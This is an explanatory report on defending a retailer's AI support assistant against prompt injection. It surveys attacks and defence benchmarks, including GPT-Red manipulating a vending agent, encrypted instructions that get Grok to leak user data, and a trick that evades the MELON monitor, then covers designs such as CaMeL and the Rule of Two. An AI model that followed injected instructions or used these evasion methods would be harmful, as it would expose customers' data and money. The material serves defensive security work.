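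The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The problem could affect many firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. The figure covers only those firms and doesn't show how many lacked an owner for their agents.

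Personal accountability can lead people to document care instead of taking it. A senior manager who must show that they took reasonable steps has more reason to commission a long report than to ask whether the refund switch works. The FCA warns against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, and a reviewer can help by checking what each person named as responsible has actually done.

### The support assistant's ownership record

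None of these financial rules applies to an ordinary retailer, but it can borrow the idea of a dated record that names a person for each responsibility. The record should fit on one page so that a duty manager can use it during an incident. The version below assumes the retailer has adopted the limits on email and refunds described earlier. The names and amounts are invented.

Following Nandakumara's division of roles, the head of customer service approved the use and accepts the risk, while security watches the logs. Before signing off the record, the reviewer asks each person named in it whether they know they are listed. Before any of them changes jobs, their manager names a replacement. The permissions maintainer checks the whole record every three months.

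| Entry | Person and deputy | What the record commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the use | Karen Pike, head of customer service, since March 2025; deputy Des Whitlock | The assistant answers customers about their own orders and handles refunds. Any other use needs Pike's agreement and another review. |
| Accepts the remaining risk | Karen Pike | An injected message could cause wrong refunds of up to £500 a day, or a wrong answer to a customer. Pike accepted this on 2 December 2026. |
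| Maintains permissions | Martin Yeo, platform engineer; deputy Lucy Farrow | Yeo keeps the list of credentials with their end dates, removes unused ones each month, and sends any new tool or input channel to the reviewer. |
| Watches the logs | Joan Tierney, security analyst; deputy Paul Rudge | Tierney compares the payment system's refunds with the assistant's log every working day. Alerts go to the duty manager at all hours. |
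| Can stop the system | The duty manager named on that day's rota; deputy Joan Tierney | Either can disable refunds or the whole assistant without asking anyone. Staff then answer customers by hand. |
| Answers for suppliers' components | Anil Bose, purchasing; deputy Martin Yeo | Bose receives notices from the model provider and the courier, and reports any change to the reviewer before it takes effect where the contract allows. |
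| Settles disputes and approves restarts | Ruth Cole, operations director; deputy the finance director | A disputed permission stays off until Cole decides. After an incident, the assistant restarts only with her signature. |
| Next review | Karen Pike arranges it | June 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, credentials, input channels or users change. |

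## The case for launching first and relying on model defences and monitoring

Completing such a record and doing the work behind it could take the retailer several weeks, during which customers couldn't use the assistant. People who favour launching first would give it to a small group of customers straight away, rely on the model to resist injected instructions, watch the logs and fix whatever goes wrong. Developers and security practitioners have made the arguments for this separately, and some of them would reject the conclusion, but together the arguments make a serious case.

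### Why launch first?

A data flow diagram doesn't show how a model will respond to real customers. Naresh Raheja told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways testing did not reveal, which is an even stronger objection to a review done on paper. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI found several faults by attacking a running system. The company aimed GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injection weaknesses, at an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. A reviewer with a list of the machine's tools might have raised the risk that a customer's message could change a price, but the live attack showed that it could.

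Reviews also go out of date. Adversa AI, a security company that rates agents, considers quarterly reassessment the minimum for accuracy because agents' memory features, plugins and MCP connections change quickly. If the retailer waits two months for a review, its supplier may have changed the product by the time the report arrives.

Delay and heavy restrictions both have drawbacks. While a launch is delayed, customers with late parcels keep waiting for a person to answer. A Sophos author writing in SC Media has seen pilots fail because the organisation restricted the agent until it was useless. The same article calls the threat "still mostly theory", since the best-known attacks are research demonstrations, and notes that no enterprise-scale catastrophe has happened yet. The author still advises organisations to assume that attackers will take control of the model, so the article supports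 the premises about these drawbacks but not the conclusion that organisations should launch first and rely on model defences and monitoring.

Staff who cannot get an approved tool may use an unapproved one. A support worker at the retailer could paste a complaint into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no logs and cannot revoke access. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, the security researcher Eugene Neelou says that coding agents and agents that operate a computer usually bypass procurement because employees sign up for them directly. This shows that staff adopt tools without asking, but not that being refused a tool causes them to do so, although that seems likely when the tool saves them an hour a day.

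A limited release might avoid both problems. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) recommends that new deployments "launch narrow, prove controls in production, then expand deliberately". If only fifty customers can use the assistant, a fault affects few people and the retailer can fix it before the wider launch.

Model developers can also fix weaknesses from one release to the next. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every production model since GPT-5.3. An attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. OpenAI expects to keep improving GPT-Red and says its successors "will help make future GPT releases safer". A retailer that switches to the newer model gets the improvement without redesigning anything. This is a form of iterative deployment,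 in which a developer releases a system and uses its failures to improve the next version, although much of OpenAI's learning here happens in its own tests, before customers use the model.

Boris Cherny, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, makes the boldest claim about how well model defences now work. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that with several defences layered around Claude Opus 5, the success rate of prompt injection "drops to ~0". If that holds for the retailer's assistant, the privilege rule would forbid a lot of useful work to stop attacks that almost never succeed.

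### The defences that would have to hold

These defences, called guardrails, rely on the model's training, its instructions, or a filter on its input or output. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives the email about a late parcel, and the email contains hidden instructions to look up other customers.

The earliest protection comes from the model's training. Developers train a model to rank instructions by their source, so that the retailer's standing instructions outrank anything in an email. OpenAI does this partly by setting models against each other. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red, the attacking model, earns a reward for causing a failure, while the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Requiring them to complete the task matters because a model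 could otherwise resist every attack by refusing all emails, which would make it useless.

The application can also use a technique called spotlighting, which separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model how to treat each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a detector called Prompt Shields. A detector is typically a smaller model that reads the email and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the likelihood is high enough, the software withholds the email from the main model.

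An output filter checks what the main model produces. At the retailer, it might block a reply that contains another customer's address or a link to an unfamiliar site. Monitoring software checks the record of tool calls, and can alert the duty manager or stop the session if the assistant suddenly searches two hundred customer records.

An attacker can try to get past each layer separately. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, attacked xAI's Grok. A web page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. A filter that scanned the page could read only scrambled text, but when a user asked Grok for a summary, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. The instructions were to build another "key" out of the user's personal data and send it to the attacker's address.

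### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Researchers had usually tested defences against fixed lists of known attacks, and many defences did very well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps trying. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their attacks all followed the same cycle. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses the results to write the next batch. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

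- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write better attacks from the scores it receives.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising texts, much as a breeder selects and crosses plants.
- In human red-teaming, more than 500 people competed to break the defences.

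Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks. The rest address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | Adds specially optimised wording to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
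| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

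The defences had done far better on the fixed tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

An attacker who knows how the MELON defence works can evade it. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the returned content probably prompted it, and MELON raises an alarm. The successful attack told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising, so the tool call appeared only in the run with the user's request.

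People did even better than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every scenario. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time.

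These percentages don't predict how many malicious emails would succeed against the retailer. MetaSecAlign's 96% is the share of cases in which the search found wording that worked, and most of the texts it tried failed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they fed the detectors' confidence scores back into the search, whereas a stranger emailing the retailer sees at most a reply. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, and they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

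The paper also gives a reason to expect better results from newer models. In earlier work on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training in which the attacks adapted alongside the model produced meaningful robustness to attacks of that kind. OpenAI follows the second approach by pitting GPT-Red against defending models. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is impressive, but the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to how it would fare against an unfamiliar attacker using a new method. On several tests of indirect injection, the kind the retailer faces, OpenAI reports accuracy above 97%, which still allows a failure rate of up to 3%.

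### What developers report for their 2026 models

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a test of indirect prompt injection by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

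| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic came out ahead in this comparison, which it published itself, but later results from Gray Swan suggest that low rates are not limited to Anthropic's own reporting. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests, which it says it funds itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The article gives no separate injection figures for Claude Opus 5.5 or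 GPT-6.2 Astra, which the tracker also covers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, so the choice of model matters a great deal to a retailer that relies on the model's resistance.

A low rate may also depend on which attacks were tested. PromptArmor, a security company, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built on long business tasks, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% rate contradicts the claim to be the only one, but both companies found attacks that worked.

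The same model can resist attacks much better in one setting than in another. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. When professional red-teamers attacked the model in a browser, across 129 web environments, the rate before safeguards was about 31%. Its single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's test was 0.5%. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports an even larger difference across 950 agent runs, in which one DeepSeek model always carried out injected instructions that came through tool results but never those that came through memory.

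Opus 5 appears to be much better at resisting prompt injection in the browser than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. Like the Trajectory Labs result, this applies only to Anthropic's models in Anthropic's own product, so the retailer would have to test its own assistant.

### How a low rate accumulates

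An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

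Real attempts are not independent, as results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates from a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99. The average attack success rate is then 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. The vulnerable system fails every time, though, and the retailer can't tell from the average whether its assistant is that system.

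Attackers can also raise their success rate by learning from failed attempts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adjust to each answer. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell for Amazon's models, including from 64.9% to 30.9% for Nova Micro. Many of Cisco's attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to instructions hidden in a document, but an assistant that replies to emails gives strangers a similar chance to adjust their attacks.

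The retailer may not see most attempts. An attacker can open an account with the same model provider, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise on it, so the first email to reach the retailer might be the five-hundredth attempt. Blocking senders after three suspicious messages would do little to stop such an attacker. With enough people trying, some will probably succeed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

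### Can monitoring and repair keep up?

The competitors also had to keep the user from noticing the attack. Relying on monitoring assumes that someone will notice an attack in time to prevent the harm.

The AI Risk Quadrant, published in June 2026, rates 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how good their defences are. Neelou and colleagues judge that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Another 37% keep good logs but have weak defences against the harm itself, so the logs would mainly help investigators afterwards. Almost all the agents (98%) have the full lethal trifecta, and only 11% combine broad capabilities with strong defences. The report also found no public evidence for 83% of the defences that vendors claim.

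Adversa AI says that an automated AI system collects public documents and research and assigns the scores, and that people review the results it flags. The project's raters did not attack the agents, so the 38% is inferred from documentation rather than measured in timed tests. The 83% measures what outsiders can verify. The method deliberately gives low scores to defences without public evidence, though they may still work well. This encourages vendors to publish evidence but can make a secretive company's product look worse than it is. The method also scores each agent in its default configuration, so a customer who has turned on optional protections may be safer than the rating suggests.

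Adversa leads the project and sells agent security, although reviewers from several other organisations contributed. The project acknowledges that two raters might reach different scores, and it has low confidence in its scores for input and output guardrails, the defences on which launching first depends most. The 100 agents were chosen to cover ten classes of product, so the percentages do not describe the whole market.

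The overall score has a further problem. It is

Score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

where A is the attack surface, B the potential damage and D the strength of the defences, with 7 counting as adequate. A higher score is meant to be better. An agent with no defences, an attack surface of 8 and the maximum damage of 10 scores 3.85, while an agent with adequate defences and a potential damage of 3 scores only 3. The formula does this because it treats the power to do damage as useful capability. A buyer should ignore the overall score and read the three parts separately. The 11% figure doesn't have this flaw, because it uses only A and D.

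The report's finding that running tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage is less informative than it sounds, because the damage score consists largely of things that tools can do. The 38% figure is more useful to the retailer as a question to ask about its own assistant. If a refund leaves the account in two seconds and an alert takes ten minutes, monitoring can limit the number of bad refunds but cannot prevent the first.

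Repair can also be slow. The retailer can switch off a tool in a minute, but it can't fix a weakness in someone else's product. SC Media reported on 20 August 2026 that Grok was still leaking data through the encrypted-instruction attack, although xAI had known about it since June. Microsoft took months to patch EchoLeak. Customers of a product with an unpatched flaw can only wait, restrict what the product can reach or stop using it.

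Many organisations may also lack the means to monitor their systems and respond. Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* found that most organisations planned to deploy agents but only 29% felt prepared to secure them, Help Net Security reports. An organisation that launches before a review because it is short of time may also be too busy to read the logs.

### When launching first is reasonable

The tests support part of Cherny's claim, because the best models of 2026, in their makers' own products and with every safeguard on, resist nearly all the attacks in published tests. Whether that is good enough depends on how many attackers try and how much harm a success would do. If fifty attackers a year each make 15 attempts, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, the owner should expect about one successful attacker a year. The true rate in the retailer's set-up could easily be ten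 times higher, given how much Opus 4.8's results varied.

One successful attack a year is tolerable for the summariser of public product reviews, which can do little harm. The same is true of a tool that drafts replies from a single customer's order, if staff read each draft before sending it. A coding agent could reasonably start work without a long review if it runs in an isolated environment with no live passwords and no access to the company's systems. A trial with invented customer records can show how the assistant behaves, with almost no risk. Amy Chang of Cisco similarly thinks controls should match an organisation's stage of adoption, and sees no need for detailed agent tracing while a company is only beginning to integrate language models.

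One successful attack a year is too many if it could expose every customer's record. Launching first is also unwise if the system can pay out money immediately and without a limit, or if nobody has the time and authority to stop it. Better models lower the chance of such losses, but the retailer would discover that its assistant was too risky to launch first only after the data had leaked.

To know which kind of system it has, the retailer must still check the tools, credentials and routes by which data could leave. For a simple assistant, this takes an afternoon. The retailer could then launch a limited version the same week. Twenty staff would use it to draft replies, and the assistant could access only the order in question and could not email other addresses or issue refunds. The retailer could use the trial's logs to see what customers ask and how the model responds, and to decide which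 permission, if any, to add next.

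## The case for standard safe designs in place of individual reviews

If every team at the retailer ran its own trial, each would have to work out which permissions are safe to combine. The security team could instead work this out once and approve a few designs, each with its tools, credentials and limits already set up. Teams that built from one of these designs could launch without asking, and would need a review only if they wanted something different.

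Standard safe designs would save a lot of time. A security team that spends three weeks on each review can examine about seventeen systems a year, while one approved design can cover any number of systems. Product teams that can launch without waiting for a review also have less reason to avoid the security team. These designs protect a system by limiting what it can do, so the protection still works when a guardrail fails. Correcting a design can fix every product built from it, although a mistake in the design also affects them all.

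NCC Group, a security consultancy that tests its clients' AI applications by attacking them, comes close to this view. It describes several designs that it says have prevented whole classes of vulnerability in real deployments when developers built them properly. It says simplified versions may suit some businesses, but advises those businesses to have a security partner check that the simplification adds no new risks. NCC Group sells such checks, and it gives no figures for how well the designs performed.

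### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers the simplest basis for an approved design. It names three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. Meta intends the rule to apply until research produces a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

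A team can choose which property to remove. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders (removing A), run in a test environment without private data (removing B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and holds the user's details, so it keeps A and B. To limit C, a person confirms each booking, and the assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. An agent can also change which property it lacks during a session. For instance, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

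Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He argued that this combination can do harm even without private data. Suppose the retailer has an agent that answers public posts from the company's social media account. It holds no customer data, but a stranger's post could still get it to promise everyone a 90% discount. Meta's text is more cautious than the diagram was. It says the rule prevents only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't replace least privilege.

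The example also shows that the rule depends on what counts as a "sensitive system". If the company's social media account counts as one, the agent has all three properties and a person must approve its posts. Otherwise, the agent can launch freely. A security team that adopts the rule should settle such cases in advance, or two product teams may reach opposite conclusions about the same account.

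### Separating the reader from the tools

Willison proposed a more elaborate design in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output, only a reference to it, such as "$email-summary-1". It can use that reference to display the item to the user, and ordinary software then fills in the text.

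NCC Group describes a similar "gatekeeper" design for a shopping assistant. One model instance can manage the customer's account, and another summarises product reviews but has no access to the account. A malicious review can cause a wrong summary but not an unwanted purchase. Both instances can use the same model, because only their tools and inputs differ. The summary can carry the attacker's instructions, so NCC Group replaces it with a placeholder in later prompts to the instance that manages the account.

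Even perfect separation of the privileged and quarantined models doesn't prevent every attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the name and address from them. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan then runs as intended but sends the document to the attacker.

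In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a version that needs no injected instruction. An invoice contains the attacker's account number, and an agent told to pay the invoice pays the attacker.

### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email.

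1. **The plan.** The privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the latest email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address.
2. **The reader.** The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the format of an email address. It can't call tools or change the program.
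3. **The labels.** CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Since the address came from an untrusted email, the address is untrusted too.
4. **The policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy for that tool. Fetching the latest email is always allowed, while sending one requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address isn't on the trusted list, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

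SPA, the later design by Girrens and Wang, uses ranked labels. When the levels form a simple scale, the labels on a value v that the program computes from x₁ to xₙ are

I(v) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

C(v) = max(C(x₁), …, C(xₙ))

where I is how far the system trusts the value and C is how confidential it is. A tool call goes ahead only if I(v) is at least as high as the tool requires and C(v) is no higher than the recipient may receive. The attacker's account number therefore stays untrusted however many steps it passes through. SPA also saves the labels with the data, so an invoice the agent stored on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday.

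Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. They report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which promotes a rival design, later reran the test and found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on but became much less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so separating the models gave little protection without the policies in that test.

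CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's privileged model needs a full description of each tool's output because it writes the program before any output exists. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

CaMeL controls where data goes better than it controls the data's content. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still make the summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies further gaps, including that CaMeL assumes the user's request is safe and that an attacker could infer secrets through side channels, such as the time a task takes. A request can be unsafe if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

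Some requests let a document's contents determine what an agent does. One AgentDojo task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the rerun without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, using any of the tools. The models were still separated, but an attacker could choose the actions.

CaMeL also needs a trusted request to plan from. The retailer's assistant has none when it answers email automatically, because the request comes from the stranger who wrote the email. CaMeL would fit better where a member of staff starts each task.

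### Six patterns and their costs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They ask instead which limited agents could do useful work safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table shows how six patterns apply this principle and the trade-offs of each.

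| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody put on the list, and choices that depend on a result | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside content | Changing the plan in response to what it finds | Change what a planned email says |
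| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the restricted answer | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles quarantined text only by reference | Planning that depends on what the text means | Corrupt a value, such as Bob's address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks it can't program in advance | Change text that the program passes on |
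| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words once they have determined the action | Replies that take account of the user's wording | Influence the choice of action |

How much an agent loses by planning first depends heavily on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because the contents of an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of a query, notice that they don't answer the question, and try another query.

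### Redesigning the support assistant

The action selector suits the retailer's automatic replies because it doesn't need a trusted request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a furniture shop's chatbot, which compares each message with a list of permitted requests and carries out a listed request if it is close enough to the message. The chatbot blocks legitimate requests that the developers didn't think of.

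In the retailer's version, the model reads an email and picks one of five actions: report an order's status, start a return, cancel an order, request a refund from staff, or pass the message to a person. As in the earlier form-based design, ordinary software confirms that the order belongs to the sender, then carries out the action and sends a prepared reply. The model never receives the customer's record or the result of the action.

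| Original function | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Email any address | Lost, so the three departments need another tool |
| Explain an order in its own words | Lost, because all replies are prepared in advance |
| Use notes from earlier complaints | Lost, so staff have to read them |
| Look things up on public web pages | Lost, except that software can query the courier's tracking system |
| Use details from attachments | Lost, although a photo can help the model choose "start a return" |
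| Answer several questions in one email | Lost, so these emails go to a person |
| Decide what to do after seeing a result | Only where a programmer has written the next step |
| Issue refunds | Lost, so staff issue them |
| Run open-ended searches for staff | Lost, so staff use the ordinary search page |

An attacker who controls the model can now do little more than start a return on their own order or waste someone's time. How much the retailer has given up depends on what its customers write about. The new assistant can do most of the old one's work if eight emails in ten ask where a parcel is, but if most are complaints that need judgement, it is little better than a web form, and the retailer could build that instead. The retailer can find out before writing any code by checking how many of a few hundred old emails fit the five actions.

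### Newer measurements of the trade-off

The loss of usefulness can be much larger than in CaMeL's own results. In the AgentDojo test by Girrens and Wang, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on, and no attack succeeded with them on. On a version of the benchmark in which tasks depend on earlier ones, turning the checks on reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

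Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive action. The checks are meant to stop this, but many legitimate tasks require it, such as paying an invoice using the account number on it. CaMeL's policies can make an exception for a particular tool, while SPA applies one uniform rule, which may partly explain why SPA lost more. Exceptions restore useful functions, but someone has to judge whether each one is safe.

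*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a different kind of design, based on the accounting principle that nobody should approve their own request. A planner proposes an action, a gate applies written rules to it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor checks the records. Jing assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, so the test starts after the model's defences have failed. The attacks disguise forbidden commands, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way.

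| Configuration | Disguised attacks allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files a program can change, produced the last large improvement. It also caused all the refusals, because the gate allowed changes to a temporary folder that the sandbox protected. Coordinating the two better might allow some of the refused tasks to succeed without weakening security.

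Jing, an independent researcher, ran the tests on one Windows computer with a benchmark he had built. The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing simulated the sandbox for the full benchmark. When he ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6% of those he could evaluate succeeded, but none were attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. The study still gives good reason to include a sandbox in any approved design for agents that run commands.

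### What Chrome has adopted

Google has put part of this research into Chrome. In December 2025 it announced protections for Chrome's agent, which browses and acts for the user. They include the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that Google says draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. In the business version, Google Cloud says, the critic receives only the metadata of proposed actions and vetoes any that don't fit the user's goal. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task.

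Chrome's design differs from CaMeL because its main planning model reads web pages before deciding what to do. Google acknowledges that this makes the planner inherently vulnerable to indirect injection. A browsing agent has to respond to what it finds, so a plan written before it opened the first page would often fail. Chrome lets the planner adapt to what it reads and relies on the critic to catch bad decisions.

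NCC Group would object, since it says a language model should never validate another model's output. Chrome's critic has some protection because it doesn't read the page, but its veto still depends on judgement rather than a fixed rule. If a hotel's web page persuaded the planner to book a more expensive room, the booking might look consistent with the user's request. Chrome's adoption shows that isolating a checker is practical in a mass-market product, but it is weak evidence of whether people would accept CaMeL's restrictions.

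### What a reviewer still has to check

A team can believe it has followed an approved design when it hasn't. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing defences often include only some of the necessary parts or connect them in ways that weaken them. One example is Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with a written policy. Progent passes unrestricted outside content to a model that can update the policy, so an attacker can target that model. A reviewer needs to trace what can change the policy, because a checklist would confirm only that the system has one.

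To check the redesigned support assistant, the reviewer could send test emails and read the complete prompts that follow. If a developer has added the last order result to the prompt to make replies friendlier, the assistant no longer follows the pattern. The reviewer should also confirm that ordinary code checks the order number and the choice of action.

Jing found four defects in his own system by running attacks, and none by reviewing the design. In one, the gate approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In another, an attacker could use the same approval twice. A careful reviewer might have caught the first by asking what an approval covered, but the defects are a good reason to attack a standard design before anyone copies it. The security team can devote much more time to testing code that thirty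 products will share than to testing a single assistant.

The policies need a separate check, because the system will enforce even a bad one. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the retailer's policy trusted any email address in its customer database, an attacker could add one by opening an account, then have the assistant send private data to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Such questions depend on the business, so a standard template can't cover all of them in advance.

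Software could do some of the checking. Meta suggests that tools might declare which of the three properties they have, so that a system could allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval. This works only if the declarations are true. The retailer shouldn't rely on a declaration from the unknown publisher of an MCP server, so its security team would have to classify the tools itself.

A developer who adds one convenient tool may not think of it as a new design, so the retailer shouldn't leave product teams to decide what counts as a departure from the standard one. It can use the change-control rule that triggers repeat reviews instead. A team could then release a new prepared reply the same day but would have to wait for a review before releasing a new free-text field.

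## Why security teams are left out of deployments

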